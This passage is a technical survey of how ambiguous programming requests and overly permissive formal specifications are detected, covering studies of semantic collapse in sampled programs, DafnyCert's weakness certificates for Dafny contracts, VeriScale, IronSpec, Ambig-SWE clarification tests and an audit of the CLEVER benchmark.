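Richter and Papadakis tested whether unclear requests actually lead a model to write programs that conflict with each other. They use the term "semantic collapse" for cases where a request has several reasonable readings but repeated sampling produces only one. The collapse is benign if the user intended that reading and "detrimental" if not. The samples agree in both cases, so their agreement doesn't show whether the reading is the intended one.

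Their main example, from MBPP, is a request for the maximum of a mixed list. On the list `[3, 7.5, "a"]`, the task author's program would return 3, the largest integer, but every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote would return 7.5, the largest number. The model's programs all behave the same way, so there is no input to show the user on which they disagree.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on HumanEval, MBPP and 182 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition tasks. For each task they sampled up to ten programs and grouped them by their outputs on the benchmark's test inputs. They counted a collapse as detrimental if all ten programs behaved alike and none was correct.

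With the original wording, this happened on about 3 per cent of HumanEval tasks, 10 to 16 per cent of MBPP tasks and 18 to 32 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks. The researchers then used versions of the MBPP tasks that Papadakis and other colleagues had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory for an earlier study. On these, the rate was 23 to 55 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

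The count doesn't separate a misread request from an ordinary bug that all ten programs share. This matters most for LiveCodeBench, where the tasks are hard and making the wording vaguer had almost no effect on the rate. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*: competition tasks state the same facts several times, in the prose, constraints, format rules and worked examples, so a model can often recover a missing requirement from elsewhere in the task. Removing a constraint sometimes helped, because the constraint had been pushing the model towards the wrong standard solution. On HumanEval, where a task is a short comment and little else, vaguer wording clearly did more harm than good.

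The MBPP figures are better evidence about misreading, because those rates rose sharply when the wording got worse. But every task in the researchers' benchmarks is flawed, which is not true of real requests. The rates at the top of the range are also probably due in large part to the contradictory tasks. If a request contains two incompatible requirements, the model has to break one, and nobody could tell from the text which one its author would give up. Still, the rewriting did not create the whole problem, because the mixed list comes from the original benchmark.

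In practice, a tool has no benchmark test inputs to use, so it has to generate its own. Richter and Papadakis tested this with 1,000 generated inputs per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, detrimental collapse became slightly more common on most of the flawed benchmarks. This makes sense because a model that misses a possible reading of the request is unlikely to generate the input that would expose it.

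They also simulated the conversations that ClarifyGPT is meant to produce. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs and generated a question whenever the programs differed. Another model, which had access to the intended program, supplied the user's answers.

| Rewritten tasks | Pass rate without questions (%) | Pass rate after questions (%) | Points below the original wording | Wrong, and no question asked (%) |
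|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 24.5 | 32.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 62.0 | 49.7 |
| HumanEval | 71.4 | 82.9 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.7 | 31.9 |

When MBPP tasks were worded ambiguously, scores fell by 39.4 points, and asking the user questions recovered 14.9 of them. But on 23 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, the user got a wrong program without being asked a question.

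After all the questions, 48.7 per cent of the ambiguous tasks ended in a wrong program, and more than half of these failures came after the model had asked something. Some of the tasks are too hard for the model, which fails about 24 per cent of them even with the original wording. In other cases it asked about the wrong thing. The questions come from differences between the model's own programs, so if two programs share a basic misreading and differ only in how they handle empty lists, the user gets a question about empty lists.

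### How many versions are enough?

An obvious response is to sample more programs. Suppose that each new program has a probability ε of behaving differently from the ones so far. The chance that k independent programs all miss the alternative is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the number of samples has to be at least

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

The formula gives 299 samples for a 5 per cent chance (δ = 0.05) of missing an alternative that appears in one program in a hundred (ε = 0.01). Richter and Papadakis round this to 300. Ten samples can establish little even if they all agree, because an alternative that the model produces a quarter of the time has about a 5.6 per cent chance of not appearing in them (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). With 25 samples, an alternative produced about 11 per cent of the time has a similar chance of being missed.

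Generating more programs helped only a little in their tests. Increasing the number from ten to 25 reduced GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse from 11.1 to 8.5 per cent on the original MBPP tasks, and left it at 3.0 per cent on HumanEval. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.8 to 1.0 lowered the MBPP figure by less than a percentage point.

Richter and Papadakis consider 300 samples per task too expensive, at over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about a dollar per function. That would add up across a large codebase, but it is a small price for a function that moves money or checks passwords. If 300 samples really did rule out a hidden choice, they would be worth paying for in functions like these.

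Matching programs don't rule out ambiguity in the request, because they show what the model tends to write, not everything the request permits. After 300 matching programs, a user can be fairly confident that the 301st will match too. But the request may permit a reading that this model would produce once in a million attempts, or never. A user who wanted the product of only the odd digits but forgot to write "odd" is in this position, as is anyone else whose intent is unusual, and these users most need the warning.

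The bound also assumes that the test inputs can expose the difference between interpretations. If none of the test lists contains a decimal number, the largest integer and the largest number are always the same, so sampling more programs wouldn't reveal the difference.

An easier precaution is to show the user an example even when all the programs agree. Fakhoury and colleagues note that TiCoder's tests can still be useful in that case. A user who sees that `[3, 7.5, "a"]` gives 7.5 can object even if every program gives that answer. But it is hard to pick that list out of all possible lists without a disagreement between programs to guide the choice. A tool could instead ask a model for the possible readings of a request, which takes a different ability from writing the program.

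### Would other authors, or other models, disagree more?

Even if one model keeps making the same choice, different authors might choose differently. Engineers hoped so long before language models, when they proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's output is used. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made programs easier to write.

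The scheme depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both should fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with students at two American universities. Given the same specification and working separately, the students wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

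Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. In a passage that Ganssle quotes on his engineering blog, Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

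Knight and Leveson had suspected as much, because people tend to stumble over the same hard parts of a problem, such as boundary cases. Their experiment is weaker evidence about vague requests, though, since they had worked to remove the vagueness. An earlier study with three versions had run into unexpected ambiguities in the specification, so they rewrote it, and when a student's question revealed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. They found that separate authors share mistakes even when the request is fairly clear. The experiment doesn't show whether 27 people would also read an unclear request in the same way.

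Language models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The models again chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce, though on some questions their answers were spread across the options.

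A more recent test suggests the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and on average 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Finding open choices, however, doesn't require a majority. One dissenting program is enough to produce a distinguishing input, and the user can then choose between the outputs. On the Colombian questions, at least one model was right 98.4 per cent of the time, so on about 14 per cent of the questions the vote was wrong even though a minority of models had the right answer. By this measure, several models are a fairly good source of alternatives, though their vote is a poor way to choose among them.

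That is the best case for mixing models, but it is weaker for code. An exam lists the possible answers, so a model that guesses will sometimes pick the right one. A request for a program has no such list, so a possible reading of it can be missing from every model's output. Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file with Ansible, and all six misread the request in the same way, so asking six more might not have helped.

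Mixing models for variety would also produce more differences that come from plain bugs. According to Kim and colleagues, the more accurate two models are, the more their errors coincide, so getting variety would mean including weaker models. The user would then have to answer more questions, many of them about outputs that no sensible person could want.

Comparing several AI-written versions of a program would still be worth trying on real requests, which none of these multiple-choice studies did. But all the versions, whether they come from one model or ten, are attempts to do what the user probably meant. They will rarely include a program that meets the letter of the specification but is plainly not what anyone wanted, so someone has to write that program on purpose.

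## How can a deliberately wrong program show that a formal specification is too permissive?

A specification is too permissive if even one unwanted program meets it. One way to test a specification is to try to write such a program without changing the specification. If a verifier accepts both the original program and the new one, but they give different outputs on some valid input, then the specification allows more than one output for that input. Someone can then compare the two outputs and decide whether the difference matters.

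Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to do this automatically for programs in Dafny. In one of their examples, a program takes the heights of a ladder's existing rungs and the longest step a climber can manage, and returns the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can get from the floor to the top. If the only rung is at height 463 and the longest step is 1, the ladder needs new rungs at every height from 1 to 462, so the answer is 462.

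The contract requires inputs with at least one rung, a step of at least 1, and positive heights in ascending order, but its only condition on the output is `result >= 0`. DafnyCert replaced the whole body of the program with `result := 0`, and the verifier accepted it because 0 is not negative. For the ladder with one rung at 463, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

The original program works, so nobody using it would notice a problem. But if someone rewrites it, or asks a model to write a new one from the contract, a version that never adds a rung would pass the verifier. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that supplied the example, labels this contract "strong".

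### How DafnyCert finds the second program

DafnyCert starts by generating up to 200 valid inputs per program and recording what the original program returns for each. It recognises common preconditions and builds inputs to fit them. If a program requires a sorted list, for example, generating random lists and discarding the invalid ones would leave few to test with, because a random list of numbers is almost never in ascending order.

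Next, DafnyCert makes mutants of the program. Some changes are small, such as adding 1 to a number or swapping the first two elements of a list. Another replaces the whole body with default values, as in the ladder example. Dafny checks each mutant against the unchanged contract. DafnyCert then runs the mutants that pass on the stored inputs, and stops as soon as one mutant's output differs from the original's. It has to run them because many mutants look different from the original but behave exactly like it.

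The crudest change, replacing a program's body with default values, exposed the most weak contracts. In a sample of 491 programs, 431 had weak contracts, and 68.7 per cent of those accepted the replacement even though it does no work.

Contracts this loose are also common elsewhere. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications that language models and older tools had written for Java programs. Of these, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, and only 35.6 per cent both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

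### Evidence that anyone can check

When DafnyCert finds a second program, it writes a certificate of weakness, a file containing the original program, the contract, the alternative program and an input on which the two programs' outputs differ. Anyone with a copy of Dafny can check the certificate with two commands. The first proves that both programs meet the contract. The second runs both programs on the input, checks that the input satisfies the precondition, and confirms that the outputs differ. If both commands succeed, A(x) has at least two members for that input, which is the definition of a weak specification.

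A certificate of strength is harder to produce, since no number of examples can show that a second output is impossible. It needs a proof that any two admitted outputs for the same input are equal:

for every valid x and all y and y′, if Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′), then y = y′.

DafnyCert gets this proof by writing a short test program that calls the original twice on the same input, then asking Dafny to prove that the two results are equal. When Dafny checks a call, it uses only the called program's contract and ignores its code, so the proof can't rely on the code being deterministic. The two results could be any outputs the contract allows for that input, so the proof succeeds only if the contract allows just one output for each input.

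For the ladder, Dafny can prove only that both results are at least 0, not that they are equal. Another program in the dataset adds each pair of neighbouring numbers, so `[1,2,4]` becomes `[3,6]`. Its contract fixes the length of the result and the value of every element, so only one output is possible. Dafny still needed a hint, because it did not automatically prove that two lists with the same elements in the same positions are equal.

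This proof shows that the contract admits at most one output, which would also be true if it admitted none or if no input were valid. The original program rules out the first possibility because it meets the contract and so always produces an admitted output. To check for the second, DafnyCert adds the statement "false" to the end of the test program and runs Dafny to try to prove it. Dafny can prove it only if the assumptions contradict each other, so DafnyCert discards the certificate if the proof succeeds. But Dafny may miss a contradiction, so a certificate of strength still assumes that at least one valid input exists.

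Zeng and colleagues had already used a similar proof to recognise strong specifications, and DafnyCert builds on theirs. But showing that a specification is weak takes separate evidence, because a proof can also fail when Dafny needs extra steps. Dafny couldn't prove the equality for 72 of the strong contracts in DafnyCert's dataset until someone supplied such steps, often as a separate lemma.

Users don't have to trust whoever produced either kind of certificate. A separate validator regenerates the original program, the contract and the surrounding checks from the benchmark, then compares them with the certificate byte by byte, so nobody can substitute an easier contract. It also rejects any proof step that assumes something without proving it. A fault in the search can therefore cause DafnyCert to miss a certificate, but cannot make the validator accept a false one. Users still have to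 trust the validator and Dafny, and for certificates of weakness this includes Dafny's compiler.

When the automatic search failed, the researchers gave 336 unresolved programs to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5. The agent could submit a certificate, see why the validator rejected it and try again. Because the validator checked each certificate, nobody had to judge whether the agent's reasoning was sound. The agent produced a valid certificate for every program, 279 of them on the first attempt, for about $90 in total.

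### What the benchmark labels had missed

Silva and colleagues collected 3,910 verified programs from VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis, counting each method as one program. DafnyCert certified 91.3 per cent of them automatically, in about 58 hours of computing time. The agent certified the rest, except for four certificates that the researchers completed by hand. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak.

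The certificates contradict the benchmarks' own labels for 638 methods, or 16.3 per cent.

| Benchmark | Methods | Labelled strong, proved weak | Labelled weak, proved strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 19 | 1 |
| VeriEquivBench, all files | 3,692 | 315 | 303 |
| VeriEquivBench, files with one method | 1,534 | 252 | 88 |

VeriEquivBench labels each file as a whole, so the fairest comparison uses only files with a single method. Of the 359 specifications labelled "strong" in those files, 252 (70.2 per cent) were weak.

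The labels "strong" and "weak" reflect how each specification was produced, not the result of a test. A language model wrote the "strong" specification for each problem directly from the description. In a later step, a model wrote code that passed the verifier, and the specification attached to that code became the "weak" one. Zeng and colleagues managed to verify only 161 of the strong specifications. Silva and colleagues examined ten of the 88 "weak" specifications that they had proved strong, and all ten matched the task. For five of those tasks, the supposedly strong version had no postcondition.

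The 70 per cent figure probably also exaggerates how loose the strong specifications were as a group. DafnyCert can handle only code that passes the verifier, so the researchers excluded 2,612 methods that did not. Looser specifications are easier to satisfy, so those that remained were probably looser than those excluded.

The Dafny-Synthesis result is less dramatic but more worrying, because people judged which specifications were strong. They labeled 185 of the 218 strong, but 19 of those, about one in ten, allowed more than one output. The exercises are short and meant for beginners, so a reader has the best chance of spotting a gap in them.

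### Changing the output instead of the program

A tester can also look for weaknesses in a specification without writing a program. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), Lahiri uses tests as a stand-in for the user's intent. A good specification should accept each test's correct output and reject a wrong output put in its place. The score is the share of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

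In his later survey, Lahiri gives the example of a contract for finding the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 wrote it, and expert reviewers had labelled it strong. It has two conditions:

- if a value is in the result, it is in both input lists;
- no value appears twice in the result.

For the lists `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]`, the correct output is `[2,3]`. If the tester changes the output to an empty list, the contract still accepts it, because the first condition restricts what may appear in the result but doesn't require anything to appear. Changing "if" to "if and only if" (in Dafny, replacing `==>` with `<==>`) requires every shared value to be in the result, so the contract rejects the empty list. Lahiri's method found three mislabelled specifications in all, plus two with copy-and-paste errors that human reviewers had also missed.

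An altered output that the contract accepts shows that the contract is too permissive just as conclusively as a second program does, because one could write a program that returns the altered output on that input and otherwise behaves like the original. So in principle the two approaches find the same weaknesses, and the choice between them is practical. Altering outputs works before anyone has written the program, but it needs tests with known answers and a way to evaluate the contract on concrete values, and such evaluation is often hard for logical contracts. DafnyCert needs a finished program that passes the verifier, but no tests.

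The tester also has to choose the altered outputs carefully. If the tester had changed `[2,3]` to `[17,90]`, the faulty contract would have rejected the altered output and looked better than it was.

In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) get better wrong outputs by having a stronger model attack specifications that other models wrote. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, write specifications for a task. GPT-5.3-Codex then tries to write programs that satisfy those specifications but get the task wrong. If it fails, the researchers remove a condition from the correct specification and have GPT-5.3-Codex attack the weakened version. They run the resulting programs on valid inputs and keep every wrong output that at least one model-written postcondition accepted.

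For a task that asks for a list in ascending order, the attacking programs include:

- one that returns the list unchanged, which gets past a contract that only requires the same numbers;
- one that returns an empty list, which gets past a contract that only requires ascending order;
- one that repeats the first number until the list is long enough, which gets past a contract that requires ascending order and the right length.

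Another program reverses the list. This gives the right answer on `[0,-1,-2,-3,-4]`, so it takes a different input to expose the error. Bai and colleagues therefore run each attack on many inputs.

They applied the method to Verina, the benchmark from Ye and colleagues. The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114, and the model calls cost less than $60. GPT-5.5 scored best of the eight models they tested, but the share of its specifications that passed fell from 68.8 per cent on the original tests to 44.4 per cent on the expanded ones. Some of that drop may come from the many correct outputs and invalid inputs they also added. Still, the original tests clearly accepted many bad specifications.

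VeriScale needs a correct program to identify wrong outputs, so it suits benchmarks better than new requests. For a new request, the attacking model could still find an output that the specification accepts, but the user would have to say whether it was wrong.

### Verified systems with gaps in their specifications

Textbook exercises are easy to specify badly because nobody depends on the result, but systems built by verification experts have had the same weakness. IronFleet, for example, includes a verified system that runs copies of a service on several servers so that the service keeps working if one server crashes. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so if a client's request to add 1 to a counter arrives twice, the counter should still go up by only 1. IronFleet's code ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require this.

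Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) discovered the omission in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. According to Silva and colleagues, the researchers wrote a small patch that disabled the removal of repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. The patch was a deliberately wrong program like `result := 0`, but in a codebase of about 34,000 lines. A developer tidying up the code could have made the same change by accident without causing the proof to fail.

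Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, two of them in specifications and most of the rest in unverified code around the proof. Their search was largely manual and took more than eight months. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues aimed to automate some of this work in *IronSpec*, which mutates the specification instead of the program.

If a contract requires each number in a list to be at most the next one, IronSpec might change "at most" to "less than" and check whether the existing program still verifies against the stricter contract. If it does, the original contract allows two equal numbers in a row, which the program never produces, and the developer should ask whether that was deliberate. Mutating the specification is useful because specifications are usually much shorter than programs, and because a tool can often discard useless mutants automatically by proving that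 they are no stricter than the original.

IronSpec's mutations alter existing conditions, but the worst weaknesses come from conditions that nobody wrote. For example, a contract for sorting might require each output number to be at most the next, but not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A correct sorting program would fail this contract if "at most" were replaced with any other comparison, so these mutants don't reveal the missing condition.

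IronSpec has a second, much simpler check for such omissions. It warns if no postcondition in the contract mentions the input, or if part of the output is unconstrained. This check, about 300 lines of code, led to five of the ten specification bugs that Goldweber and colleagues found in six verified systems. One was in TrueSat, a tool for solving logic problems, where the postconditions of one method did not depend on any of its inputs. Two others were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The contracts for encrypting and decrypting covered only part of the result, so a different implementation could have put anything in the rest.

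A warning of this kind only suggests a bug, since a contract may leave something unspecified on purpose. Goldweber and colleagues confirmed these five bugs by writing faulty programs that still passed verification. The developers of the six systems agreed that all ten bugs were real.

### When the search finds nothing

A specification can be weak even when an automatic search fails to show it. DafnyCert's search left 340 methods undecided, and 268 of them later proved to have weak specifications. In 107 of these cases, the search had generated no valid inputs. In another 96, it had run surviving mutants on at least 50 valid inputs without finding a difference.

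Many researchers instead report a mutation score, the share of mutants that the verifier rejects, which should be close to 100 per cent for a tight specification. DafnyCert falls back on this score for the undecided methods, and calls a specification strong only if the verifier rejected every mutant. This rule was barely better than guessing. The verifier rejected every mutant for 21 of the weak specifications. It also accepted at least one mutant for 61 of the 72 strong specifications, because some mutants behaved exactly like the original program. A cut-off of 83 per cent would have separated the two groups much better, but choosing that figure required already knowing which specifications were strong.

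Misu and colleagues show why such scores are hard to interpret even for a small program. Their example program swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A specification that required nothing scored 0.09 instead of 0, because the verifier could not complete an unrelated check in some of the mutated code. An exact specification could reach only 0.94, because two of the 33 mutants behaved the same as the original program.

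Small mutations also rarely produce a program that follows a completely different reading of a task. If a contract accepted both readings of the duplicates request and nothing else, changing one operator in a program written for one reading would almost never produce a program for the other. A person or a model that understood the task would be much more likely to write one, and the agent that finished DafnyCert's certificates did find alternatives that the mutations had missed.

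DafnyCert also can't detect a precondition that excludes inputs the user cares about, because it tries only inputs that satisfy the precondition. A model-written contract for the letter-swapping program required the character to lie between "A" and "z" in the computer's character order. That excludes "+" and "~", which the program should return unchanged. If someone corrected the postcondition so that it specified the exact result but left the precondition alone, DafnyCert could certify the contract as strong, even though a program that crashed on "+" would still meet it.

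### Judging what the search finds

A certificate of weakness proves that a contract accepts more than one output for some input, but not that the user would object to any of them. Lahiri's corrected contract for common elements is still weak because it accepts both `[2,3]` and `[3,2]`, which is fine if the user thinks of the result as a set. So the 3,323 weak specifications in DafnyCert's dataset are not necessarily all mistakes. Silva and colleagues say that a weak specification is necessarily wrong only when the task has a single right answer for each input.

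Someone therefore has to judge each pair of outputs, which is much easier than judging the contract itself. A person who has never seen Dafny can tell that a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 needs more than zero new rungs, but might read `result >= 0` and find nothing wrong with it, because it is true of every correct answer.

A harmless difference can hide a serious one, though. Suppose a contract for removing duplicates requires only that every number in the result come from the input and that none appear twice. For `[1,2,3,2,4]`, a mutant that swaps the first two elements of the result might return `[2,1,3,4]`. DafnyCert would stop there, and a user who didn't care about order would decide the contract was fine. But the contract also accepts `[1,3,4]`, and even an empty list. It would make sense for the tool to search again, ignoring any difference the user has called harmless.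 Here it could ignore order when comparing results, and would probably find the empty list straight away.

DafnyCert's definition covers only deterministic programs, not ones that use randomness. A program that shuffles a deck of cards can give a different result each time, so two different results may come from the same program. An unwanted program might always return the deck in its original order. Each output would be acceptable, because a fair shuffle can produce that order. As with the program that copied a secret, the fault is visible only across several runs.

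If a specification allows only one output for each input, a search for alternatives has no second output to show the user. Such a search could not have exposed the contract in Dafny-Synthesis that required the wrong output. Someone had to compare that contract with the task to find the error.

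## What must a model be able to do for this to work?

A deliberately wrong program can show that a specification is too permissive, but someone has to write the specification first, and before that someone has to notice what the request left open. A model that is to do all of this for a user needs six abilities. Given the request to remove duplicates from `[1,2,3,2,4]`, it must:

1. notice that the request doesn't settle what happens to the 2s;
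2. ask the user about it in a way the user can answer;
3. list the readings a reasonable person might have in mind, here keeping one 2 or removing both;
4. write a specification that matches the user's choice, for example one that accepts `[1,3,4]` and rejects `[1,2,3,4]`;
5. write code that meets the specification;
6. prove that the code meets it.

Failures at the last two steps are easy to see because the verifier rejects code it cannot prove correct. Earlier failures produce no error message, whether the model overlooks an open choice or writes a precise specification for the wrong interpretation.

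### Noticing a gap and asking about it

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the first two abilities on real software. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human annotators had judged these issues clear enough to work from. GPT-4o then shortened each one to a summary that kept the technical terms but lost much of the detail, such as code snippets and error messages. A coding agent had to change the project's code to resolve the issue, and tests determined whether it had succeeded.

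The researchers separated three steps: noticing that information is missing, asking for it, and using the answer. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered only from the full issue. If the agent asked about anything else, the simulated user replied that it didn't have the information.

To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave each agent either the full issue or the summary, along with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction said that the agent could ask questions if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to check that it had everything it needed before going on, and the strong one said that asking questions was critical to success.

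| Model | Summaries it didn't ask about, neutral (%) | Summaries it didn't ask about, strong (%) | Full issues it asked about needlessly, strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the strong instruction, only Claude Sonnet 4 did well both at questioning the summaries and at leaving the full issues unquestioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best under the moderate instruction, where it failed to question 9 per cent of the summaries and questioned 24 per cent of the full issues. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, so its low miss rate is little evidence that it could tell the two apart. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary SWE-bench issues, so a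 model can evidently be good at programming and still not ask for missing information.

This should have been an easy test, since the summaries looked very different from the full issues and left out more detail than real users' vague issues usually do. But only questions in the first three turns counted, so an agent that explored first and asked later would be scored as having missed the gap.

For the other two steps, the instructions required the models to ask questions. Llama 3.1 asked 2.6 questions per issue on average, and they tended to be too general, such as whether any workarounds existed. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per issue, and Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information with four. Both Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know.

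The user's answers helped every model, improving results by up to 74 per cent over the summary alone. With a summary and answers, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 89 per cent as many issues as it did with the full text, compared with 59 per cent for DeepSeek-v2 and 54 per cent for Llama 3.1. Not every answer was useful, though. Qwen 3 Coder still searched for the files it needed to change after the user had told it which ones they were.

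These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one, so the exact rates matter less than how much they changed with the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 let 44 per cent of the summaries pass under the neutral instruction and 18 per cent under the strong one. It was therefore probably capable of noticing the gap in many of the summaries it let pass under the neutral instruction.

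The models almost never asked questions when the instructions didn't mention them, so their ability (what they can do when told to) differs from their disposition (what they do otherwise). Semantic collapse could have a similar cause. A model that can describe the awkward reading of a request when asked may still write the usual program every time. A tool that relies on the model to point out ambiguities unprompted will therefore miss many of them, and would do better to require a list of open choices before the model writes any code.

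### Listing the readings of a request

The best evidence on whether a model could supply such a list comes from an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, the model must turn an English description into a formal specification in Lean and prove that specification equivalent to a human-written one. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification. In the original 2025 evaluation, no system completed all of these steps on more than one problem.

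Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran the benchmark with three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent had to argue that its own specification was wrong, that the reference was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description.

The agents found 80 of the 161 references faulty, whereas an earlier check based on random testing had flagged only 18 entries. The researchers sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted all of them and is correcting the benchmark. The list of faults came from Claude's runs, but at least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 had also flagged the reference in 77 of the 81 affected entries (the 80, plus one with faulty helper code).

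Most of the faults were mistakes in using Lean, which affected 48 references. The most common, found in 15 references, was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". For example, if a function should return the largest number in a list, a correct specification is "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number". Writing "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number" makes the specification false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can meet it. Another 12 references lacked parentheses, which can turn a condition into one that requires nothing. In 21 references, the author had misinterpreted the description.

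A model that fails to match a CLEVER reference may have written the better specification, or it may have chosen another reasonable reading of the problem. For instance, one problem asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether a month can have a single digit. For 13 entries, the reference was sound but Claude never matched it, because its specifications followed other, equally defensible readings.

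Sosso and his co-authors tried to close this gap by asking Claude for "all and only" the admissible readings of each description, up to four per entry. They did this for the 105 entries on which Claude's previous run had not produced a match. Claude wrote 290 candidates, of which 15 matched the reference, on 11 entries.

Fifteen out of 290 understates the ability, because only 24 of the 105 entries had a sound reference, and a good specification shouldn't match the reference on the other 81. Claude's list included the reference's reading on nine of the 24 sound entries. Claude had already matched five of those nine in its first run, with a simpler prompt, so asking for every reading added four.

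The matches on the other two entries were worthless. CLEVER counts specifications P and Q as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both:

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

Here f is a program and x is an input. If no program can meet P and none can meet Q, both sides are false for every f, so the statement is true even if P and Q describe unrelated tasks. In both cases, neither the reference nor Claude's specification could be satisfied.

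Nine out of 24 is a weak result, though the researchers had selected these entries because Claude had failed to match them before. Users may also not care about many of the differences. Of the 142 disagreements the researchers classified, 73 concerned edge cases, such as what to do with a negative number or an empty list. Whoever wrote a reference may never have deliberately chosen how to handle these cases.

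Longer lists also introduce errors. Guidelines had cut the number of entries on which Claude's own specification was at fault from ten to two, but these faults returned when Claude tried to cover every reading, most often as missing requirements. A user choosing from the list would find some options that nobody could have meant.

Recognising a reading also seems easier than coming up with it. In the run with the guidelines, Claude compared its specifications with the references and called 31 pairs equally defensible. In those cases, Claude accepted the other reading once it saw it, but had written only its own. This is a reason to show users and models concrete alternatives, whatever their source, instead of asking whether a request is clear.

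### Writing a specification that matches the intent

Once the user has picked a reading, the model has to express it exactly. The agents mostly managed this on CLEVER's small functions. Across all runs, Claude wrote at least one valid specification for 98.8 per cent of the entries, GPT-5.4 for 93.2 per cent and Kimi K2.5 for 87.0 per cent. A specification counted as valid if the agent that wrote it judged it a fair reading of the description. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but this is a weaker standard than proof. Claude achieved a proved match on 65 of the 80 entries with a sound reference.

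Agarwal and colleagues set harder problems and scored the results without a reference. They took 581 tasks from Codeforces and drew many of their tests from the site's "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. A hack often comes with a real program's wrong output, so it can show whether a specification would have accepted that output. The models had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task, and a specification had to pass every test.

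Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77 per cent if tested only on valid inputs and correct outputs, because many of its specifications accepted all of these but also accepted some invalid inputs or incorrect outputs.

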